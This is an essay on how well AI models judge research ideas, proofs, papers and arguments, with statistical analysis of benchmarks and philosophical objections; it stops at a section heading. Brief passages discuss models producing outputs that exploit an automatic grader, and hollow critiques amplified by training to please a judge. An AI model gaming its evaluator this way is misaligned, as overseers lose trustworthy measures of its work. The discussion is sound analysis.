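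Wen and colleagues report that each expert agreed with the majority 75.1 per cent of the time, and they compare this with how often conference reviewers agree. The figure overstates the experts' agreement because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69 per cent of the time, so the experts had hardly any shared opinion for a model to copy.

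Benchmark results showed that the system was right and the majority of experts wrong on at least seven of the 45 pairs. This is a counterexample to the claim that models can only echo people. It should not be surprising, since the system's training answers were experimental results rather than human verdicts, and for the same reason it doesn't tell us what a model could learn from verdicts alone.

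The training results don't seem to be the only source of this ability. Training on the same 6,000 pairs raised GPT-4.1 from about 52 per cent to 77, but the older GPT-3.5 only from 45 to about 54. GPT-4.1 had presumably learned a great deal from reading papers, and training on the results taught it which parts of that knowledge to use. Papers report the results of experiments as well as discussing research, so a model that reads them learns from outcomes even when nobody trains it on a list of winners.

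Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning did not help. Wen and colleagues kept only the reasoning that had led to correct predictions, and the trained model scored 48 per cent.

They also say that models without this training did no better than guessing, but their scoring makes that hard to tell. As in *Tampered ML*, a model got credit only if it chose the better idea in both orders of presentation. A model that answered at random would therefore score 25 per cent, but one that stuck to an arbitrary favourite in each pair would score 50. If the untrained GPT-4.1 was consistent on, say, 80 per cent of pairs, its score of 52 would mean that it was right on 65 per cent of those, which is better than guessing.

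Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, use the same scoring rule and treat 25 per cent as chance. GPT-5 scored 61 per cent on their pairs without special training. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, started at 20 to 25 per cent and reached 77 after training on results. Those pairs all came from language processing. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the trained versions of Qwen mostly scored between 41 and 49 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 46. The study didn't test any people.

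Surface cues explain some of these successes, but probably not most. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and their system's accuracy held up. They also had a language model suggest patterns in the system's choices, such as a preference for specialised methods, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81 per cent of the time when the pattern pointed to the winning idea and 69 per cent when it pointed to the loser. The system therefore relied a little on the patterns, or on something correlated with them, but was usually right even when they pointed to the wrong idea.

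One of the Qwen models is a harder case. Mule and colleagues rewarded it for correct predictions and let it write its reasons first. During training its reasons got shorter, and it often ended up writing that an idea was better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates. It was still right 71 per cent of the time and did better than the other versions on unfamiliar fields. Evaluative competence requires good reasons as well as reliability. This model was fairly reliable, but the reasons it gave were worthless, and nobody knows what its predictions were actually based on.

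Qwen's training data may also have included some of the winning methods, since many of them were well known by the time it was built. Wen and colleagues ruled out this explanation for their own system by testing it on 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, which took researchers about 103 hours each to implement. The system got 21 right (63.6 per cent), but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

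### Grading proofs

A proof either works or it doesn't, so proofs should be a cleaner test of a judge than research ideas. IMO-Bench is a set of tests based on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In its grading part, the judge sees a problem and a model's solution, but no correct solution or marking scheme. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares the judges' marks with those of human graders on a seven-point scale. Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) was accurate 50.2 per cent of the time. Its average error was 18.4 per cent, or about 1.3 points if that is a percentage of the full scale.

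This looks bad beside the automatic grader for another part of IMO-Bench, whose marks have a 0.93 correlation with human marks, according to *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026). But that grader gets a correct solution and a marking guide. The IMO-Bench researchers also added up its marks over 30 problems before comparing them with human marks, so generous and harsh marks partly cancelled out. If a grader's typical error is 1.3 points on one problem and the errors are independent, its typical error on the average of 30 problems is about 1.3 / √30, or 0.24. Such a grader can rank models well and still be a poor guide to whether a particular proof is right. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from averaging and how much from having the correct solution.

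Human graders also disagree about proofs. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics, had several people grade the answers to 18 questions. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave the same grade 56.2 per cent of the time and came within one point of each other 89.6 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. They agreed 93.7 per cent of the time about whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7 per cent of the time about whether the solution contained faulty logic. Some of them were grading questions outside their speciality, whereas a specialist normally grades each question.

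The two scales are different, so Deep Think's 50.2 per cent can't be compared directly with the 56.2. But the human figures make it doubtful that a perfect judge would have scored close to 100. They also show that mathematics only partly settles the mark for a flawed proof. A computer can verify a complete formal proof step by step, but somebody has to decide how many points to give a good idea that fails halfway.

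A model may have an advantage here because Olympiad problems and their solutions are widely available online. A model that has memorized the standard solution is in much the same position as a grader who has been given it. But the flawed attempts were new, so the model couldn't have memorized their marks. Deep Think's score is also a year old, and models have since settled problems that had been open for decades.

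A grader that scores well in tests may become less accurate once other models start writing for it. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, models write proofs and revise them using automatic criticism, which could lead them to produce proofs that satisfy a grader rather than correct ones. The researchers had Olympiad medallists, problem writers and mathematicians mark a full set of proofs from each of two Gemini models without seeing the automatic marks. They would have taken much higher marks from the automatic grader as a possible sign that the models were exploiting it, but the two sets of marks were close.

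### Catching mistakes

A judge can get a respectable score by approving nearly every answer. In *JudgeBoard*, Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked openly available models whether answers to mathematics problems were right or wrong. The dataset supplied the correct answers, and GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, produced the answers to be judged. About half of the model's answers were wrong, so a judge that approved all of them would be right about half the time.

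| Judge | Wrong algebra answers caught | Wrong number theory answers caught | Wrong probability answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 57% | 83% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40% | 60% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 27% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5% | 11% | 7% |

The overall accuracies imply that none of these four judges rejected more than about 4 per cent of the right answers. Almost all their mistakes were acceptances of wrong answers. Mixtral's overall accuracy of 53 per cent in algebra came from accepting nearly every answer, right or wrong.

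The dataset has been public for years, so many of the correct answers may well have been in the judges' training data. If so, approving wrong answers is a worse failure, since a judge only had to compare each answer with the correct one from its training. These models are small by current standards, though, and the newer ones in the table were much better at rejecting wrong answers.

Models that review whole papers tend to have the opposite fault of flagging errors that aren't there. GPT-5.5 found about 72 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted in papers when it read them passage by passage, but users complained about false alarms. These matter more when serious errors are rare. If 5 published papers in 100 contain a serious error, and a system flags 70 per cent of those papers and 20 per cent of the sound ones, it will flag 3.5 flawed papers and 19 sound ones, so about five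 out of six flags will be wrong. An editor might still find the system useful if checking a flag takes ten minutes, but a flag alone is not enough to conclude that a paper is flawed.

This is also why a test with planted errors should include a realistic number of sound papers. Someone then has to confirm that those papers are sound, which is much more work than planting errors.

### When the reviewers are the standard

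Scientific conferences accept or reject thousands of papers a year, but these decisions are an unreliable answer key for AI reviewers because different human reviewers would often have decided otherwise. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has measured this by sending some of its submissions to two committees that worked separately. In 2021 the committees reached the same decision on 75.8 per cent of these papers, according to a figure cited by Wen and colleagues.

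That sounds better than it is. Suppose for simplicity that each committee accepted a quarter of the papers. Two committees deciding at random would then agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5 per cent, so kappa is

κ = (0.758 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.35.

The committees disagreed on 24.2 per cent of papers. Half of these, about 12 per cent of all submissions, are papers that the first committee accepted and the second rejected. Since the first committee accepted 25 per cent of submissions, the second would have rejected nearly half of those.

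One can also estimate how often a perfect judge would match a committee's decisions. If each committee makes the wrong decision with probability e, independently of the other and equally often for good and bad papers, two committees agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Setting this to 0.758 gives an e of about 0.14, so a judge that was always right would match a committee about 86 per cent of the time. A program that rejected everything would match it 75 per cent of the time. Only 11 points therefore separate a perfect reviewer from a useless one, and any errors that the committees share will make the two even harder to tell apart.

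So when an AI reviewer agrees with a conference's decisions about as often as a second committee would, this shows that it is no more erratic than people are, but not that it is right. If it agreed much more than 86 per cent of the time, we should suspect that it had picked up the committees' shared prejudices or had seen the list of accepted papers, which conferences publish.

People have also used peer review to test AI systems as authors. Wen and colleagues mention the best-known case, in which reviewers for a workshop at ICLR, another machine learning conference, accepted a paper written entirely by AI. The system's developers had chosen the best three of 256 candidate papers by hand, because judge models were too unreliable to do it, and the reviewers accepted one of the three.

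*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work on their own for long periods, on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Each paper's original authors graded the agents' work, because the researchers considered blind peer review overstretched and too dependent on chance. These graders had spent months on the question, so they were far better placed than an ordinary referee to see whether the agents had made progress, although they may also have preferred their own approach. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

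### METR's finding on judgement

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, came to a similar view in its Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026. Cooper and colleagues quote one section title, "Agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts". The report also describes agents as exceptionally strong on problems where it is easy to check progress and try many approaches. Kanke adds that METR looked at how four leading AI companies used agents and saw no sign that any company let agents decide its research agenda or budget.

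In November, METR published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the tasks called for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of how the models did. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

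These findings seem to conflict with the experiment in which the models did best. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) aimed to measure skill at choosing experiments separately from skill at programming. The model under test described each experiment in words, another model wrote and ran the code, and the first model read the results and decided what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight AI research tasks and kept them secret, so no model could have seen the answers. They recruited 24 researchers experienced in the subject, paid them to read up on it, and gave them the same programmer model and the same 40 hours on one powerful chip. At least two people tried each task, and the best attempt served as the human baseline.

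The score is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed to reach the same result.

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a result that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It got more out of each experiment than the best human did, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

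Jaffe and Sherburn point out that they designed the tasks to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback. Somebody else had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. A model that picked a poor experiment soon got a low score and could try something else. Given METR's own distinction between problems that are easy to check and the rest, one would expect good results on such tasks. For the two NeurIPS papers, the agents had a question but no score to improve.

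Feedback matters more the longer a project is. Someone who makes the right decision 95 per cent of the time has only a 13 per cent chance (0.95⁴⁰) of making 40 decisions without a mistake. Human researchers are in the same position, and they manage because they notice that something has gone wrong and go back. A test like BrainBench consists of separate questions, so a wrong answer loses one mark and doesn't affect the next answer. The same error rate could ruin a month of research if nothing exposed the first mistake.

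Bounded tests also don't measure how well models choose questions, which seems to be where they are weaker. Kanke gave six models seven papers that had been public for a few weeks to about two months. Each model proposed five small experiments at a time, forecast whether each would reach a threshold the model had set, and ranked them. Other models then tried to run all 415 proposals. The forecasts beat a simple base rate, but a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the proposals, forecast about as well as the one that had read around the subject and designed the experiments. The experiment a model ranked highest was no more likely to be the most valuable than the one it had written down first. This last result is only partly independent of opinion, because three models decided which experiments were valuable and no people checked their decisions.

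A forecast can be a poor measure of judgement even when an experiment settles it. Four of Kanke's proposals were to test whether a model's own errors do more harm than random ones, and all four experiments supported the idea. The predicted difference was at least 5 percentage points in three of the proposals, which counted as successes, and 8 in the fourth, which counted as a failure.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models took up many of the same tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete plans that people pursued. Experts who read proposals and papers without knowing which were which thought the AI proposals lagged furthest behind in their chances of success. The comparison is a little unfair, since the human papers had already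 succeeded well enough to be published, while nobody had weeded out the failures among the proposals. A good direction that everyone else had missed would also have scored badly on resemblance to the published work. Zhong and colleagues checked for this and found that the experts rated the proposals with no human counterpart lowest of all.

Timing may explain some of the gap between METR's finding and the *TasteVal* result, since METR's report covers agents from early 2026 and Opus 5.5 came later. According to Newsroom America, METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This rating seems inconsistent with the claim that none of the designs was useful, but the two statements may refer to different models or standards. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain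 hard to establish.

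## Can a judge trained on human verdicts become better than the people who gave them?

The system that beat experts at predicting which research idea would work had learned from experimental results. There are no such results for arguments about free will, so a judge of those arguments has to learn mostly from people's verdicts. According to the echo version of the critics' claim, such a judge can at best repeat those verdicts, including the mistakes in them.

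Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that one kind of imitator can't be more accurate than the best of its sources. This is a model that has learned exactly how often each answer occurs in its training data and answers at random with the same frequencies. Suppose the data come equally from three people who are right 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the time. Each of the model's answers is in effect one person's answer picked at random, so the model is right 60 per cent of the time. With other sources, the model's accuracy is still an average of theirs, which can't exceed the highest among them.

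But a model can give the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, or the average of the marks it predicts people will give, instead of answering at random. Some of people's mistakes then cancel out.

### What averaging removes

Suppose the right mark for a critique is t, and each rater gives it t + b + e. Here b is a bias that all the raters share, and e is the rater's own error, which is independent of the others', averages zero and has variance s². The average of n raters' marks is off by b plus the average of n independent errors. Its expected squared error is

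b² + s²/n.

Suppose everyone marks one point too high on a ten-point scale (b = 1) and each person's individual errors are typically two points (s² = 4).

| Number of raters | Expected squared error | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 1 | 1.0 |

A model can get this benefit even if each critique in its training data has only one mark. Random slips on different critiques are unrelated, so a model that fits many marks at once tends towards the mark that critiques of that kind usually get. Even a single rater's slips can average out. Emery Cooper's marks in the LMCA test moved closer to her group's final average when she simply rechecked them, so some of her first errors were slips. A model trained on her marks could be a better judge than Cooper working quickly, but it would also learn her settled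 opinions, including any that are wrong.

Votes work similarly. If three raters are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78 per cent. With eleven raters it is about 92 per cent. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that the probability of such a majority being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows, provided each member does better than chance.

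This depends heavily on the raters making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that half the questions are easy and each rater gets 95 per cent of them right, while the other half contain a trap and each rater gets only 45 per cent right. Each rater is still right 70 per cent of the time overall. A majority vote of eleven raters will get almost all the easy questions right but only 37 per cent of the traps, or about 68 per cent overall, which is slightly worse than one rater alone.

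### Chess learned from weaker players

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from Lichess, a free chess site that rates its players by their results. They trained three models, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Their training did not include the rules, the players' ratings or any reward for winning.

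A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses. With the temperature close to zero, the 1000 and 1300 models nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability, and both reached a rating of around 1500. At ordinary temperature they did not surpass the players they learned from, as the theorem predicts. The models were rated in games against a chess program rather than people, so the comparison is indirect, but that is unlikely to explain a gain of more than 400 points for the weaker model.

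Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder. If they blunder in different ways, the most common move in a position may still be a good one. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but the gain was much larger in a few positions, presumably those where blunders were likely.

The 1500 model did not surpass the players it learned from. In positions common enough to compare, the stronger players' moves varied less, so a vote among them had less disagreement to resolve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player is not like a 2000 player who does. Players rated 1500 may lack knowledge that hardly any of them has, which a vote among them can't supply. The researchers say their result is evidence that a model can remove errors,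 not that it can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model could surpass its sources. They invented a world of fictional facts, had simulated experts write about it, and trained small language models on the writing. When 100 experts each knew a fifth of the facts and made independent errors, the model got more than 80 per cent right.

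When non-experts share misconceptions, the majority may be wrong, but a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. With enough experts who did this, the model got nearly everything right, although each expert knew at most a tenth of the facts. Peer review partly meets this condition, because editors look for referees who know the subject, but public argument about free will probably doesn't.

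Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know where someone was born, and another might know who governs that place. Their model answered 34 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for simple shortcuts. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60 per cent. So a learner can get more from a body of writing than any of its writers knew. But these were factual questions, and combining two facts is much easier than improving on two people's judgement.

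### Learning from a weaker teacher

A student model with a lot of prior knowledge can also avoid some of its teacher's errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones across 15 language tasks. The larger models began with an average accuracy of 75.1 per cent, while the smaller models, which had already been trained on the tasks, averaged 79.2 per cent. After training on the smaller models' answers alone, the larger models averaged 82.5 per cent.

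The teachers got some questions wrong that the students could get right after training on correct answers. On those questions, students trained on the teachers' labels were right 72 per cent of the time. The labels apparently helped the students to use knowledge they already had. Human marks might do the same for a model trained on a great deal of philosophy, which would help explain how 343 marked critiques could improve the Qwen judge so much. But Goel and colleagues' tasks had correct answers, and nobody knows whether a model would correct people's mistakes about arguments as readily.

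### Can critiques teach a model to solve problems?

If evaluative discourse taught only more evaluative discourse, training on critiques should not make a model better at the work itself. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, tested something close to this. Developers usually show a model a question x and train it to reproduce a good answer. Wang, Yue and Chen instead showed it a question and an answer y that might be wrong, and trained it to write a critique c, by maximising

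log P(c | x, y).

GPT-4o wrote 50,000 critiques, mostly about mathematics and science, and judged 56 per cent of the answers correct. These are the average scores of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on six mathematics tests:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.8 |
| Imitating the unchecked answers | 35.1 |
| Imitating answers that GPT-4o had approved | 40.4 |
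| Imitating GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4 |
| Writing critiques like GPT-4o's | 57.1 |

Critiques are longer than answers, but a version with shorter critiques still scored 55.2. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o mini, the model scored 52.0.

This is good evidence that learning to criticise work can make a model better at doing it. It is weaker evidence about what human reviews can teach, because a model that was good at mathematics wrote the critiques, and they may have contained much of the correct solution. The training also took only about an hour on eight chips, which suggests that it mainly drew out what the model had already learned.

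Later results suggest that the method depends heavily on the source of the critiques. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports that training on the original short critiques worsened the performance of models that reason at length. Critiques from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, worked better than a model's critiques of its own work. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), adding critiques to training improved results on unfamiliar puzzles more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. A student acting as its own critic got most of the benefit, but as critic it had access to a correct solution.

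The two abilities also seem to be connected inside the models. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an internal direction associated with noticing arithmetic errors. Strengthening it modestly raised four models' scores on ordinary mathematics tests, and weakening it lowered them.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

One way to try to reduce a judge's errors is to have several models vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and scored their answers against the majority opinion of 100 people. The panel matched the majority 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94 per cent.

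Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

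Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so the models may have been right and the people wrong on some of those "errors". But the models' effective number of votes was also about 2 on a test with settled answers. Panels of ten people were worth between 4 and 6 votes by Kohli's estimate, which treats the people as interchangeable.

Real trap questions look much like the invented ones above. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, on average. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, yet a majority vote scored only 84.3 per cent and the best single model 90.5 per cent.

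The problem may get worse as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Judge models also favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, getting 51 per cent right compared with 41 per cent for the smaller Qwen.

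Choosing judges from different families helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two judges both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their individual rates of accepting false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20 per cent of false claims, both will accept 4 per cent of them when their errors are independent, and 8.8 per cent when the correlation is 0.3. With one method of reading verdicts from models' internal activity, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but cut shared acceptance only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, shared acceptance rose slightly.

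### How many expert marks can a judge replace?

People can correct a biased judge without removing its bias. They let it mark everything, have experts mark a sample, and use the sample to estimate how far its average is off. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much expert labour this can save when the aim is to estimate a model's overall score. For right-or-wrong marks, the number of expert marks falls by a factor of at most

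1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts'. They proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right no more often than the model it is judging. An evaluation that would otherwise need 1,000 expert marks therefore still needs at least 500, however many marks the judge adds. In their experiments the saving was often much smaller.

Without correction, a judge can rank models that are more accurate than it is in the wrong order. For example, a judge might get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets those 80 right and 10 more, so it agrees with the judge on 90 questions, the 80 they both get right and the 10 they both get wrong. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so it agrees with the judge on only 85. If the judge scores models by how often they match its own answers, it gives A the higher score even though B is more accurate.

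Dorner and colleagues name two ways around the limit of one half. Judging may be much easier than doing the task, as with a puzzle whose solution takes a second to check, or there may be plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

### What happens when a model trains to please the judge?

A judge can be accurate on ordinary work and still be a bad target for training. Suppose a model writes 1,000 critiques. Ten are excellent, 970 are ordinary, and 20 are hollow but written in a style that the judge overrates. The judge wrongly gives those 20 its top mark and marks the rest correctly, so it is right 98 per cent of the time. But 20 of the 30 critiques with top marks are hollow. If the model is trained on those 30, it will produce more hollow critiques, and the judge's accuracy will fall even though the judge hasn't changed.

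The risk is greater when the writer and the judge come from the same model family. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which judges favoured their own family even under objective criteria, and passed wrong answers at rates of up to 50 per cent.

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) shows how such training can go wrong. Researchers trained a model for five rounds on its own solutions to school mathematics problems, then gave it a harder test.

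| How the training solutions were selected | Before training | Best round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 45.5% | 46.8% | 41.4% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| Checks on the reasoning | 45.5% | 51.2% | 51.2% |

Voting helped at first, but the gains then levelled off, as we would expect if voting removed scattered errors and left shared ones. The one-point drop after its best round could be chance, but the decline without any checking is less likely to be. Only the model trained with checks on its reasoning was still improving at the end.

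### Why conceptual questions are the hardest case

In chess, a player with a mistaken idea eventually loses games because of it. On a conceptual question, researchers observe only the raters' marks. These contain the right mark plus the raters' shared bias, and averaging can't separate the two. Consistency checks can't separate them either because, as Gorbett and colleagues point out, a judge that accepts a false statement and rejects its true opposite is perfectly consistent.

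The ways around Dorner and colleagues' limit are also less promising here. Many puzzle solutions take a second to check, but the LMCA experts needed hours of discussion to settle most of their disagreements. Training data are also scarce, and more ratings from the same small group would reduce random error but not the biases its members share.

Raters from other philosophical traditions could help with those. If each tradition has its own bias, with variance u² around whatever bias they all share, then n raters spread evenly over m traditions have an expected squared error of

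b² + u²/m + s²/n.

With a single tradition, u² stays at full size however many raters there are. With four, it falls to a quarter.

This assumes that the traditions are about equally good at judging arguments, but one may be better than the others. Pooling would then dilute its judgement with theirs. Abreu and colleagues' model worked despite widespread misconceptions because people who knew a subject wrote about it more than people who didn't. In philosophy, there is no agreed way to tell who knows the subject.

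## If the verdicts are right, is anything still missing?

Suppose a model gave the right verdict on every argument, even about free will, and people had some way of knowing this. Someone who holds the no-judgement version of the claim could still deny that the model was judging. No score can refute that, but if a system that judges would behave differently from one that merely produces right verdicts, people can test for the difference. If it wouldn't, the dispute is about the word "judge", or about who has to answer for a verdict.

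### The swapped memory stick

In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning, the kind of calculation that computers excel at, from judgement, which he described as deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". He expected AI to produce world-changing reckoning systems, but thought that nothing in AI as people then conceived it came close to judgement.

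Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes fuller definitions from Smith's 2019 book. A system that judges knows the difference between appearance and reality, and it "defers", meaning it gives up its picture of a thing when the picture doesn't match the thing. A reckoning system handles representations that mean something to us, but it can't check them against what they represent.

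Smith's example is a computer that has to copy a file to the memory stick in slot A. Just beforehand, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. Smith complains that the computer doesn't notice the swap, and also that it can't distinguish "whatever is in the slot" from the particular stick its user meant.

A person might not notice the swap either, but would want the file back after hearing about the trickster. A language model that heard the story would very probably say that the file had gone to the wrong stick, so it can at least state the distinction. An experimenter could test whether it also uses the distinction in its own work. She could let the model find a flaw in an argument, then show it a version in which the author has quietly repaired the flaw, and ask whether the criticism stands. The model will withdraw the criticism if it defers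 to the argument, but repeat it if it relies on its own earlier description.

Passing this test would not have satisfied Smith, who also required a judge to be committed to its own existence and to the world, and associated judgement with wisdom and even virtue. Keer admits being unsure which parts of the theory describe a specific mechanism and which are a broader vision. Deference affects what a judge does, but commitment does so only if it leads to something, such as checking a verdict without being asked. If a model did all of that and a follower of Smith still denied that it was committed, the disagreement would be about the meaning of "committed".

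### Seven differences

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) divides human judgement into seven stages and argues that models differ from people at every one. Most of these differences suggest mistakes to look for in models' judgements.

| Difference | What people have, on this account | What could go wrong when a model judges |
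|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Senses and social contact | It takes sarcasm or a threat at face value |
| Parsing | A grasp of whole situations | It misreads a word that it has split into pieces, such as one with a negative prefix |
| Experience | Memories, and a feel for objects and other minds | It accepts a physically impossible example |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals | Its priorities don't fit together |
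| Causality | Ideas of what causes what | It fails when a causal claim is new or hypothetical |
| Metacognition | A sense of when they may be wrong | It gives a verdict where a person would hold back |
| Value | A stake in the outcome | Nothing that the verdict itself would show |

The sarcasm example is a little unfair, because a person reading a transcript can't hear the speaker's tone of voice either. One example cited as motivation is that some models would not allow anyone to harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but would allow someone to torture her for the same purpose. An experimenter can look for such lapses by using pairs of cases that differ only in how bad the act is.

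Some of these predictions already look too strong. In *Tampered ML*, Claude Opus 5 usually chose the sounder design over one in which a second factor had changed along with the one under test. It should have found this very difficult if models could only follow correlations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models lack metacognition entirely and must always produce an output, but that output can be "I can't tell." They regard such phrases as mere wording, a claim we can test by checking whether a model uses them more often on questions it would get wrong. In the BrainBench experiment, models tended to be more accurate when they were more confident.

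The list rests on a general argument. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a model's output as a random walk on a graph, where each point is a token and each path has a learned probability. They say nothing in the walk separates true continuations from false ones. This description is fair, but it leaves out how the model computes the probabilities, and any judging would happen in that computation. Bertolazzi and colleagues found an internal "true" direction in their models, which is evidence that the models represented something like truth, even though the models confused it with validity.

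In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi asks readers to imagine a doctor who has never encountered a body and has only read millions of patient reports. A patient who learned this would lose confidence in the doctor's explanations, however good they sounded. The patient would be right to worry, probably because such a doctor seems likely to make mistakes in unusual cases. If the doctor's record on those cases were as good as anyone's, it is less clear what the patient would still have to fear.

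Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that even accurate answers do harm, because people receive a finished verdict and skip the work of evaluating it. This may well be serious, but it is a harm to the reader. Someone who accepts a human referee's correct verdict without thinking skips the same work, and nobody concludes from this that the referee wasn't judging.

### An upbringing on the internet

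Collins thinks language models miss the first of three stages in which people are socialised. Small children learn to speak and pick up moral concepts at home, then school teaches them to write, and later some of them train for a specialist occupation. Collins speculates that children get their first idea of truth from parents who call the same thing by the same name every time. A language model instead starts with writing, partway through the school years, and is trained on an internet where every opinion appears alongside its opposite.

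When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six of his books. One had an error in its title and a wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two had titles altered from other people's books. The format and style were as convincing as those of a correct list.

Many critics would explain this by saying that the model isn't conscious. Collins thinks it can be explained without appealing to consciousness. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and who, like a model, starts with the whole internet and no family. The child would be conscious but would form no stable picture of the world, because nobody would have guided its reading.

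This view concerns a learner's history, and it has observable consequences. Collins regards developers' use of human ratings as a late attempt at socialisation, to make up for the model's missing childhood. If ratings are a poor substitute, a model should behave well in the situations its trainers thought of and badly in others. One could test this by giving the model a standard its trainers are unlikely to have covered, such as an unusual convention about what counts as a fair objection, and seeing whether it keeps to that standard when a user pushes for a different verdict.

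Collins and Thorne add that people assess their own expertise before they make a claim, while models do not. *More problems of large language models* (2026) includes such failures of reflexivity in its list of 13 kinds of failure, with one example of each. A single example shows that a failure can happen but not how often it does. A better test would be to ask a model which of several fields it is competent to referee in, then compare its answers with its accuracy in each. Collins and Thorne decline to define intelligence and don't rule out that people are "meat machines", so they would have little reason to call a model that passed this test a fake judge.

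### Knowing that and understanding why

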